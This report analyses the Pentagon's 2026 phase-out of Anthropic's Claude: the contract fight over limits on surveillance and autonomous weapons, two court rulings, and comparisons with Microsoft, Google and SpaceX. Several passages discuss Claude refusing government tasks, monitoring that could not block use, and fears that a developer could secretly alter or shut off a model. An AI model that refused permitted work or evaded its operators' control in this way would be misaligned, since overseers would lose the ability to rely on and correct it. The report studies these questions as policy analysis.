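Officials also disagreed about how much disruption replacing Claude would cause. Before the ban, a senior official conceded to Axios that the disruption would be massive. Michael expected it to be minimal because the department was already adopting other systems, MeriTalk reported. In September he said that the transition had "been great", that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic", and that they found Grok much faster than both.

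Michael's praise for Grok and the complaints about it can both be accurate, because a model can be both fast and inconsistent, and the rivals had released newer versions by September. A fair test would give the old and new models the same military tasks, but Michael and the staff who preferred Claude offered only their impressions.

Another official told Vincent in September that Claude on a home computer did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. That comparison is mostly about the software around the model. Claude had never been part of GenAI.mil, and the official complained of being unable to connect GenAI.mil to other programs or an email inbox, so even a perfect replacement for Claude would have been frustrating to use there.

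### Agencies that wanted Mythos during the ban

While the Pentagon was removing Claude, other parts of the government were adopting a newer Anthropic model. On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos, which it offered for defensive cybersecurity work. It briefed senior officials and gave government partners access. On 17 April Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials.

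The California court cited news reports from around that time that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying Anthropic's Mythos model, and that the White House budget office was preparing rules for other agencies to use it. NASA had cut off at least some of its access to Anthropic weeks before. The National Security Agency is part of the Defense Department, the rest of which had orders to remove Anthropic's models.

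In an interview on 1 May, Michael called Mythos a "national security moment" and said that Anthropic remained a supply-chain risk (Jain, 2026, *Pentagon CTO Calls Anthropic’s Mythos A ‘National Security Moment’*). The government could defend holding both positions because an agency can stop using a model to look for software weaknesses without endangering troops, which is different from relying on it in the middle of a military operation. But the court found that the government had offered no evidence to explain why it would work on such projects with a company it considered so dangerous.

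October is the date for Claude in the Pentagon's systems, but the government's interest in Mythos makes it hard to give one date on which "the US government" stopped using Anthropic's models. That interest also suggests a limit to how far a customer can walk away from a leading developer, because an agency may replace its current model and then find that the developer's next one does something no rival can match.

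### Other explanations for the delay

Fortune (2026) reported a week after the order that the military was still using Claude in the war on Iran, where AI was helping it identify possible targets quickly. The war might have delayed the removal, because commanders have good reason to keep a familiar tool until the fighting stops. But it also gave leaders a reason to speed up approvals, and rival developers were competing for the work. An ordinary agency with equally deep integration might have neither advantage and take longer.

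The courts had a limited effect. Most civilian agencies had acted before the injunction of 26 March, which did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and Anthropic's designation under a second law stayed in force. But the litigation kept the outcome uncertain. The California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, the day Hegseth's original six months ran out. A federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting on 25 September, four days before the last deadline (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Until then, agencies and contractors had to plan for a ruling that might make them undo their work.

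Outsiders cannot measure the removal properly because the Pentagon would not describe exactly how it used Claude before the ban, and it declined to discuss the details of the transition with Scientific American. Michael's 90% could refer to systems, users or tasks, and the remaining 10% could include the most important ones. The civilian agencies' record is fuller because the court obtained their messages, so part of the contrast between them and the Pentagon comes from the difference in records.

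The removal was probably easier because Anthropic offered to help with the move and the Pentagon could keep running the copies of Claude it already had. A customer whose developer went bankrupt or cut off the service would not have had seven months to choose a replacement.

The reason for the ban matters most when applying this case to an unsafe model. The Pentagon acted because it no longer trusted Anthropic after a dispute over contract terms, and by August the government had conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Staff who liked the tool had little reason to hurry. Davies's first memo warned of "potential catastrophic risks to the warfighter" but still allowed 180 days, which suggests the department considered a sudden stop more dangerous than continued use. Michael likewise said that Claude was part of complex systems and the department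 had to remove it responsibly.

A serious fault in the model would probably have ended the deliberate delays and the bets on a settlement, but it would not have shortened the inventories, the rebuilding of Maven or the testing of replacements. Until those were finished, the Pentagon would have had to choose between a model it knew to be faulty and methods such as Excel.

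## Did the Pentagon's dependence help Anthropic keep its limits?

Anthropic kept the two limits it had refused to give up, but it lost the Pentagon as a customer. The Pentagon probably chose to remove Claude gradually instead of immediately because it depended on the model, and this dependence may also have made officials more patient during the talks. Officials still did not accept the limits, and depending on Claude may have made them less willing to. Anthropic had no way to withdraw Claude suddenly, while the government could threaten far more of Anthropic's business than the Pentagon's own spending.

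### The negotiation

The Pentagon began using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to a court order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that by January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could choose a target, decide that the conditions for an attack were met and launch the weapon by itself. The Pentagon worked under these two limits for about two years without treating them as a security risk.

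The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a term that allowed all lawful uses and also covered the department's contractors. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the Pentagon's Emil Michael traded emails and draft contract language from early December to early March. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause. On surveillance, he argued that AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address. Better models could therefore resolve his objection to autonomous weapons, but the one to surveillance would remain until Congress changed the law.

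On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand a general rule. In a memorandum on AI strategy, he told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. This left Michael less room to compromise, because an exception for Anthropic would have encouraged other developers to ask for one.

One attempt by Anthropic to be flexible seems to have backfired. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the department could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to a limit. Michael later described this as a demand for an "approval role" in military decisions. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any such role beyond its usage policy. Still, a commander would understandably not want to call a company during an operation.

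On 3 January, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites media reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's role in the operation. Michael wrote that an Anthropic executive's question to a contractor made him doubt whether the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested that he had misunderstood. Before the Pentagon took any action, Amodei told it that the company had no objection to how the department had used Claude. The California court could not tell from the record whether the executive was asking about Claude's abilities, the law or morality.

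Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. The only detailed account comes from Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, but the government did not dispute it. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He also said the department had many other vendors, which had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on 27 February to accept the all-lawful-uses term.

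Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it refused, and to prevent it from working with the Pentagon, its partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he said he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He accepted that the military makes military decisions and said that Anthropic had never objected to any particular operation.

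President Trump issued his order to every agency the next day, threatening "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help during the phase-out. Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with the company, even on work unrelated to defence. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. He did not carry out the threat to use the Defense Production Act.

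### What Anthropic could enforce

Anthropic depended on the Pentagon and its contractors to respect the limits. On the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's safeguards can detect harmful use as it happens and sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, the monitoring gave each request a risk score but could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores. This is why the California court described the limits as purely contractual.

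If officials had used Claude to monitor Americans in bulk, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from a contractor, a whistleblower or a newspaper. It could have complained, gone to court or refused further service only after the monitoring had happened. The limits offered more protection against uses that the department would have had to plan openly with its contractors, because a contractor's lawyers might have objected.

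Anthropic could not shut off a deployed copy either. Michael told the court otherwise in a sworn declaration of 17 March, saying Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. He dropped that claim in a second declaration a week later and discussed only the risk in new versions. By the summer, the government's lawyers were saying that Anthropic's access to a running model was not the department's "true concern". They argued instead that the company could secretly change the next version before delivering it.

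Training did give Anthropic some technical influence, but it was slow and imprecise. To make Claude refuse a forbidden use, the company would have had to deliver a new model, and the department could have kept the old one while it tested the replacement. A model also has only the information in the request, which may not show whether the people in a dataset are American, or whether an officer will review a target before anyone fires.

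Anthropic had also promised not to leave the Pentagon stranded. Amodei offered several times, in private emails and in person, to help the department move to another supplier if it decided that Anthropic was the wrong one. The threat of sudden withdrawal was therefore weak, because Anthropic could not carry it out and had promised not to. In the worked example, an agency lost 33 by leaving if the developer could cut it off at once but gained 3 if supply continued for six months, and the Pentagon was close to the second case.

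Anthropic could still have withheld new versions and engineering help. The loss would have mattered more each month as the Pentagon's version of Claude fell behind newer models, but the Pentagon could have used that time to bring in a rival.

By offering to help, Anthropic gave up what little bargaining power a threat to leave might have had, but the offer helped it in court. Hegseth and Trump had accused the company of trying to "strong-arm" the military. Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, cited the offer as one reason to read the accusation as a complaint about public criticism. If Anthropic had hinted that it might stop suddenly, the government would have had much better evidence that the company was dangerous.

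### Time and a hearing

The Pentagon's dependence on Claude may have given Anthropic more time to negotiate and made officials more willing to listen. The Pentagon negotiated for about three months, and the secretary took part. An official conceded in February that Claude would be hard to replace quickly. The threat to use the Defense Production Act also suggests dependence, because a customer has little reason to compel supply of something it can easily buy elsewhere. The day after the designation, Michael was still telling Amodei that they were "very close" to a contract.

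But the Pentagon might have negotiated just as long with any large supplier, and it eventually gave Anthropic only three days to decide. It also had another supplier, at least on paper, since OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban.

The clearest benefit to Anthropic was the six-month phase-out that Trump and Hegseth allowed. Anthropic's usage policy presumably still bound the contractors that ran Claude during that time, so the Pentagon's dependence may have kept the limits formally in force for longer. Anthropic had no way to check whether everyone observed them.

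The Pentagon's dependence did little to get Anthropic a hearing in court. The company could sue because the Constitution and procurement law gave it grounds, and the military's need for AI counted against it. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend one of the two designations while it considered the case. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* reports that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against a court managing how the department obtains vital AI during a war.

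### Alarm at the Pentagon

Dependence may instead have frightened officials into looking for alternatives. Michael described it that way when he recalled the leaders' "whoa moment". His account and the Pentagon's agreements with eight other companies by May both fit the prediction that a customer who notices its dependence will pay to end it.

Alarm better explains why the Pentagon excluded Anthropic than why it wanted the limits removed. Michael's worry about a refusal in mid-operation resembles what he wrote about the question to the contractor, so the alarm probably came after the Maduro operation in January. The Pentagon had been demanding an all-lawful-uses term since the autumn. Hegseth's January memorandum also covered every AI supplier, including those that the department could easily have done without.

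Michael also had reason to defend the ban as a sober response to a danger, because he had negotiated with Anthropic and then written the four-page memo that made the case against it. The California court found no sign in the record that anyone had raised a supply-chain concern about Anthropic before the dispute became public.

The Pentagon's continued use of Claude during the war with Iran is harder to interpret, but it fits a fear of relying on one supplier much better than a fear of sabotage. If officials had expected Anthropic to sabotage the model, keeping it for months would have been a great risk. A phase-out makes sense if they feared dependence more generally, because removing Claude overnight would have caused the loss they were afraid of.

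### The power to punish

On a third reading, dependence mattered little compared with the financial harm the government could do to Anthropic. Its direct agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most about $100 million a year. Anthropic estimated that the government's full set of measures would cost it between 50% and 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even if that meant only $2 billion, the threatened loss was about 20 times the agreement's maximum yearly value.

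The loss would have come mainly from other customers. More than 100 businesses asked Anthropic what the measures meant for them, and investors raised similar concerns. A company that sold anything to the military could have read Hegseth's announcement as an order to choose between the Pentagon and Claude.

Anthropic prepared these estimates for a lawsuit in which it had to show harm. The government answered that the company's revenue had grown between April and June and that its valuation had risen. Lin gave this argument little weight because she had suspended the measures on 26 March. But her injunction did not cover the designation under the other law, which stayed in force throughout. Anthropic apparently grew despite that designation, so the wider ban on doing business with the company was probably the more dangerous measure.

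The government conceded that this wider ban had no legal basis. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department told the California court that the designation at issue there left contractors free to use Claude for work outside the Pentagon. Under an ordinary licence, they could even use it to write national-security software. Customers could not have known this in early March, when law firms were advising defence contractors to reconsider their ties with Anthropic, so the threat could do damage before a court ruled on it.

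The government's power to punish Anthropic explains why refusing hurt the company, but it did not make the company give in. Anthropic said that dropping the two limits would erode its founding purpose. It could also afford to refuse, because most of its business lay outside the Pentagon. A developer that depended on defence contracts might have accepted the Pentagon's terms.

The government may also have meant to warn other companies. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, and trade associations told her that their members feared similar treatment.

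It is less certain that signing would have spared Anthropic the penalty. In one court filing, the government said it was worried about secret changes to the model regardless of its rights under the contract. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the terms on 27 February would not have been enough. If so, the threat was a poor bargaining tool, since a company has no reason to give in if it will be penalized anyway. But Michael's "very close" email suggests a signature would have settled the matter. The email is probably better evidence, because Michael wrote it while he was trying to make a deal, whereas the lawyers wrote the filing months later to defend a decision already made.

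Of the three readings, the Pentagon's power to punish Anthropic best explains what happened. Dependence mostly slowed the Pentagon's departure. It also gave officials a reason to prepare for the next one, but it never made accepting Anthropic's limits a better option for them than leaving.

### The California ruling

Two court rulings now partly determine how much a government can punish a developer for its limits. On 27 August, the California court held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still have won by showing that it would have done the same without the speech.

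Lin identified the motive from the officials' statements. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance". Michael had written that the risk from Anthropic grew as the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

The government replied that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it, and that officials acted only after Anthropic refused a contract term. It said they would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin answered that the limits had been in place for two years, while the company received security clearances and steady praise, and that the penalties came a day after Amodei's public statement.

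The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because Amodei's statement was also Anthropic's refusal, and the penalties came one day after both. The breadth of the measures is stronger evidence. A refused contract term is a good reason to buy from someone else, but it does not explain why the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to stop using Claude, or why a defence contractor could not use it for unrelated commercial work.

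Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic a fair process by giving it no chance to answer the accusations beforehand. The company could easily have corrected the mistaken belief that it could switch Claude off. The department had also broken its own rules, which call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. The assessment came instead from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. The law also requires the secretary to consider less drastic measures, and Lin found nothing to show that Hegseth had done so.

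Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free" to select its AI vendor. The ruling therefore protects a developer from being blacklisted for what it says, but leaves the customer free to reject the developer's limits and buy from another vendor.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The second case concerned a different law, which Congress passed in 2018. Only the D.C. Circuit can hear challenges under it. Both laws let the Pentagon exclude a supplier as a supply-chain risk, but differences in how they define that risk turned out to matter.

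| | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | The same first two acts, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Result for Anthropic | Designation unlawful (27 August) | Exclusion upheld, 2–1 (25 September) |

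Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read the 2018 law broadly. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case. Under these definitions, a developer that trains its model to refuse a task manipulates the model and so denies the customer that use. The majority did not doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but held that only the company's actions matter under the law.

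Anthropic argued that it had no kill switch. The majority replied that the company reshapes Claude's behaviour in each new version, and that the department cannot rely on AI systems "trapped in amber" (quoted in Bot Mutiny). An old copy may be safe from interference, but it soon falls behind. A customer that wants a good model has to keep accepting new versions from the same developer, and each one gives the developer another chance to restrict what the model will do.

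In this part of the ruling, the majority treats the government's need for future versions as a reason the government may exclude a developer that insists on limits. Dependence therefore weakens the developer's legal position, although in bargaining theory a customer's need for future versions should help the developer keep its limits.

The majority also accepted that Hegseth had no good milder option and was entitled to make "a clean break", because checking each contractor's use of Claude would have meant delay, expense and uncertainty. On free speech, it held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for advocating regulation. It ruled that any failure to give advance notice did no harm, because Anthropic received the government's materials on 19 March, responded, and lost its request for reconsideration on 3 June.

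The two courts agree more than their results suggest. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. The courts disagree about why the government acted, but they were judging different measures. Lin reviewed the order to every agency and the ban on all business with Anthropic, which look much more like punishment than a decision about what the Pentagon will run on its own systems.

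### The government's best case

The government does not need to show that Anthropic meant harm. A commander who plans an operation around a model needs to know that it will work, because losing it at a bad moment could hurt soldiers even if the developer had good motives. Claude had refused tasks for government users more than once. A question from Anthropic had also left the department unsure whether the company thought its limits applied to an ongoing operation.

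Testing reduces this uncertainty but cannot remove it, because nobody can try every situation in advance. At the May hearing, Katsas called the model "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Even a Lawfare article that found serious legal problems with the ban granted that, from the government's point of view, Claude raised real concerns about vendor reliability.

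Another argument is that voters can remove the members of Congress and other elected officials who decide which military operations are lawful, but can't remove Anthropic's executives. If every supplier could add its own rules to the law, the department would have to fight under different private restrictions for each product it used.

This is a strong argument for rejecting Anthropic's terms, and nobody disputed that the Pentagon could reject them. But it is a weaker argument for calling the company a security risk, because every developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and the government had conceded in California that Claude itself was no riskier than its rivals. Anthropic differed from other developers by openly insisting on two limits.

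The government's best answer is that the Pentagon can decline to buy Claude and still receive it inside a contractor's product, so it needs a way to exclude the model from its whole supply chain. Lin thought ordinary procurement rules already offered ways to deal with subcontractors, but the D.C. Circuit's majority thought the secretary could reasonably want something quicker and more certain.

### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

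Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the 2018 law. She pointed out that "manipulate" appears in a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and argued that it must likewise refer to subversive and deceptive acts. A contractor that openly enforces the terms of its contract is not acting subversively or deceptively. She wrote that under the majority's definition, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the department considers unreasonable.

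Henderson also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. If she is right, the ruling weakens every developer that sells to the Pentagon, however much the department depends on it. Under the majority's reading, the secretary must still find that exclusion is necessary for national security and that no milder measure is reasonably available. But the majority accepted Hegseth's findings on both points with considerable deference, so these conditions may not restrain a future secretary much.

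Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. In its petition, it argues that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with Supreme Court precedent and Lin's ruling, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its decision, although Congress's statements about the threats it had in mind support the opposite conclusion.

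The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse bases this prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but the conflict with the California ruling gives the judges another reason to take the case.

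The exclusion remains in force for now. If Anthropic wins, it will regain the right to compete for Pentagon work, but the Pentagon can still insist on a contract term allowing all lawful uses and choose a developer that accepts it.

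## Have other suppliers enforced limits on governments that relied on them?

At least two technology companies have restricted what a government could do with their product while continuing to supply it. Microsoft disabled some services it sold to an Israeli intelligence unit in 2025, and SpaceX has limited how Ukraine's armed forces use its Starlink satellite internet. Both companies ran the service themselves, so they could cut off access directly, which Anthropic could not do on the Pentagon's classified networks. But Israel had other suppliers ready and Ukraine did not, and the two governments responded very differently.

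### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In 2022, Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic intelligence unit, reportedly began using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store intercepted phone calls between Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) cites intelligence sources who said the unit's own infrastructure could not hold an entire population's calls. The collection reached as much as 8,000 terabytes in a Dutch data centre, according to the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*.

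Microsoft's standard terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, but the company took about three years to act on an intelligence unit's use of its Azure cloud service. Some Microsoft staff knew that the unit was moving sensitive material to Azure, because the project began after a 2021 meeting between chief executive Satya Nadella and the unit's commander. However, they did not necessarily know what the unit would store there.

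The company looked for breaches and missed this one. After employees and the public raised concerns about the war in Gaza, it interviewed dozens of staff and hired an outside firm. Microsoft (2025) announced in May that it had found no violation of its terms. It added that it could not see what customers did on their own servers, or what the Israeli defence ministry did on other companies' clouds. These limits don't explain the miss, since the calls were on Microsoft's own cloud.

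The Guardian and two Israeli publications, +972 Magazine and Local Call, described the collection on 6 August. Microsoft then hired a law firm, Covington & Burling, for a second review. To protect the customer's privacy, the reviewers did not open any of its files. They examined Microsoft's accounts, internal documents and messages, and found evidence that the ministry had used storage in the Netherlands and AI services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees on 25 September that this evidence supported parts of the Guardian's report. He thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not get because of its privacy commitments.

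Business records can therefore help confirm a breach once somebody has said where to look, but they are less useful for discovering one, especially if the supplier's own staff keep quiet. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported in May 2026 that Microsoft's headquarters had investigated a claim that the Israeli office was not fully open about how the ministry used the company's systems. The head of that office and several managers responsible for governance left. Microsoft had already given employees an anonymous way to report such concerns in autumn 2025.

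Microsoft enforced its limit narrowly. It disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services, and continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. In its final report, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* (June 2026), Microsoft said it still sold the ministry software, professional services, cloud services and AI services such as translation.

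Microsoft ended its own part in the surveillance but probably did not stop it. Unit 8200 appears to have moved the calls out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, some seven weeks before Microsoft announced the cut-off. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to put them on Amazon's cloud, but neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the Guardian's questions. Military officials told Israeli news outlets that the unit had backed up the data and that the military had lost no operational capability. The officials had reason to play down the damage, but the early move makes their account believable.

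### A contract that forbids the supplier to refuse

In 2021 Israel signed a $1.2 billion cloud contract called Nimbus with Google and Amazon. Israeli officials had worried that employees, shareholders or a foreign court might push the companies to cut Israel off. According to an investigation of leaked Israeli finance ministry documents, republished by The Wire, neither company may restrict Israel's use of its services, even where that use breaks the company's own terms. A company that did so would face legal action and heavy financial penalties.

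According to the documents, Israel can "make use of any service" as long as it doesn't break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. This is close to the all-lawful-uses term the Pentagon demanded from Anthropic about four years later. Google and Amazon won the contract over Microsoft, reportedly in part because they were willing to accept these conditions.

Google replied that it had always been clear about which terms of service and acceptable-use policy governed Nimbus, and that nothing had changed. It declined to say which of Israel's demands it had accepted. Amazon said it could not see its customers' workloads. The finance ministry said that both companies had "stringent contractual obligations" to protect Israel's vital interests, but would not discuss the terms. Neither the companies nor the ministry denied the ban on restrictions in these replies.

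If the documents are accurate, Unit 8200 could move its data to a company that had promised never to do what Microsoft did. A supplier's limit has little effect on a customer in that position, and the supplier loses business by enforcing it. By May 2026, Israeli defence units had reportedly moved a significant part of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google, and Globes expected the ministry to renew its Microsoft contract on a smaller scale at the end of the year.

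The ministry nevertheless kept Windows and Office, although finance officials pressed it to adopt Google's equivalent. These everyday programs probably gave Microsoft its strongest hold on the ministry, but the company did not use them to enforce its limit. Berger asks whether a company that objects to a surveillance programme should also worry about a government's use of Word or Excel. Withdrawing these programs would have put far more pressure on the ministry, but it would also have disrupted much work unrelated to the intercepted calls.

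### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink connects small ground terminals to the internet through thousands of satellites. SpaceX, which Elon Musk runs, operates the network and can switch off service in a chosen area, a practice called geofencing. It can also cut off terminals moving faster than a set speed.

Ukraine depends on Starlink more heavily than Unit 8200 depended on Azure. The service arrived within days of Russia's invasion in February 2022, and by April 2025 Ukraine had received more than 50,000 terminals. Soldiers use them to talk to commanders, aim artillery and fly drones. Musk has said Ukraine's front line would collapse if he turned Starlink off. Reuters (2025) reported that SpaceX had more than 7,900 satellites in orbit, while OneWeb, its most advanced rival, had about 650.

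SpaceX has confirmed some of the restrictions and denied others.

| Date | Restriction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Shutdown around Kherson during a Ukrainian offensive | Three unnamed people told Reuters; SpaceX called the report "inaccurate" |
| September 2022 | No service for an attack on Russian ships at Crimea | Musk says he refused to switch it on; a biographer first wrote that he had switched it off |
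| By February 2023 | Limits on use with drones | SpaceX's president confirmed them |
| In force in August 2026 | No service over Russian territory | Undisputed |
| October 2026 | Limits on fast-moving terminals | Musk accepted responsibility; Ukraine disputes his reason |

The Kherson account is the most serious. According to Reuters' sources, Musk told an engineer to cut coverage in areas that Ukraine was trying to retake, and staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. A Ukrainian military official said that troops failed to surround a Russian position at Beryslav as a result, though Ukraine later recaptured the town. People near the front independently described losing their connections, for several hours in one case and several days in another. Their accounts are good evidence of an outage, but only Reuters' three unnamed sources connect it to an order from Musk. He had written in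 March 2025, "We would never do such a thing".

If Musk's version of the Crimea episode is right, he refused to extend service rather than cutting off existing service. Walter Isaacson, his biographer, later conceded that his own account was flawed. An army that asks for coverage and doesn't get it can change its plan, but one that loses coverage during an attack may already have soldiers in danger.

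SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, publicly defended the limits on using Starlink with drones in February 2023. Fortune (2023) quotes her as saying that Ukrainians had used Starlink in ways that were "not part of any agreement". Reuters' *SpaceX curbed Ukraine's use of Starlink internet for drones* (2023) also reported that drone use went beyond the company's agreement with Ukraine. Yet by 2025 Ukraine was fitting Starlink antennas to sea drones and bomber drones, so either SpaceX had relaxed this limit or it was not enforcing it consistently.

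### The restrictions of October 2026

On 14 October 2026, two Ukrainians who had advised the government on defence said SpaceX had restricted Starlink terminals at the front and slowed the drones that relied on them, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian military says SpaceX restricted Starlink terminals without warning* (2026). Musk answered that the US government owned and controlled Starshield, the military version of Starlink, according to Meduza's *Starshield systems are owned and controlled by the U.S. government* (2026). That evening Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said SpaceX had restored service for fast-moving terminals.

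Musk changed his explanation after CBS News published *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* on 20 October. Four days later, he said that SpaceX was behind the restriction, according to The Irish Times' *Elon Musk says SpaceX was behind Starlink restriction that disrupted Ukraine's defences* (2026). He said that Ukraine had broken Starlink's terms by using the civilian network for lethal attacks, and that SpaceX had closed this "loophole".

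Ukrainian officials rejected the accusation, according to the Associated Press's *Ukraine disputes Elon Musk's claim that its military violated Starlink's terms* (2026). Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to President Volodymyr Zelensky, said that civilian Starlink was useless for such strikes because SpaceX capped the speed at which it works over Ukraine at as little as 70 kilometres per hour. Ukraine said it had lost some of its access to Starshield, which helped it hit targets up to 125 miles behind the front and run its air defences. *Zelensky adviser slams Musk over claims Ukraine violated Starlink terms* (Cook, 2026) reports both statements.

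Musk and Ukraine agree that SpaceX restricted the service, but they disagree about which network it restricted and whether Ukraine had broken any terms. Zelensky said that Ukraine had regained full access to both networks. That is hard to reconcile with SpaceX having permanently closed a loophole, unless Ukraine got its fast connections back only on Starshield.

To apply these limits, SpaceX must know roughly where a terminal is and how fast it is moving, but it may know much less about what the terminal is for. In 2022 Musk asked US officials whether they knew where and how Ukraine was using Starlink on the battlefield. Location and speed are crude signs of an attack, so a limit based on them will also interrupt uses SpaceX doesn't object to. If Ukraine is right about its air defences, the October restriction left people less protected from Russian attacks.

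Ukraine has stayed with Starlink throughout. It has looked into European alternatives, but a senior official told Reuters that they would take time and money, while with Starlink "we have a working system". Ukraine has also tried to stay on good terms with Musk. In August 2026 Zelensky gave him one of the country's highest honours while seeking American help in persuading him to allow Starlink over Russia, according to Associated Press' *Zelenskyy gives Ukraine's Order of Freedom award to Musk* (2026). Emerson thought a weaker party could offer prestige, among other things, but it gained Ukraine little here, since the new restrictions came about seven weeks later.

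SpaceX has a serious argument for its limits. In 2022, Musk and some senior US officials feared that Ukrainian advances might provoke a nuclear attack. Russia had also warned that "quasi-civilian" satellites could become targets. Ukraine can reply that its elected government is defending the country from an invasion, and that a foreign businessman should not decide in private how far its army can advance. Martha Lane Fox, a member of Britain's House of Lords, similarly objected that Musk's "whims" dictate access to vital infrastructure.

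### Google's withdrawal from Project Maven

In 2018 Google decided to let a Pentagon contract expire rather than cut off its software. The year before, it had begun supplying the Pentagon's new Project Maven with software that picked out objects in drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a letter of protest, and some resigned. In June 2018 Google's head of cloud computing told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019, Gizmodo reported at the time. Google then published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

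The Pentagon depended little on Google because the project was young, the software did one fairly narrow task, and analysts could still watch the footage themselves. Google also gave many months' notice. Its own engineers worked on the project, so employees knew enough about its purpose to object. Microsoft's reviewers lacked that knowledge in May 2025.

The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, including Palantir, whose Maven Smart System later ran Claude. It did not blacklist Google, which won a share of the department's main cloud programme in 2022. Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025. Google's refusal did little harm to either side, but it lasted less than seven years, so a government that waits may see a supplier drop its limits without being pressured.

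### OpenAI, Google and xAI on Pentagon networks

The companies that replaced Anthropic at the Pentagon are less free to refuse government uses of their models. In a January memorandum, Hegseth gave officials 180 days to add a term allowing all lawful uses to AI contracts, and GSA has proposed a similar rule for civilian agencies.

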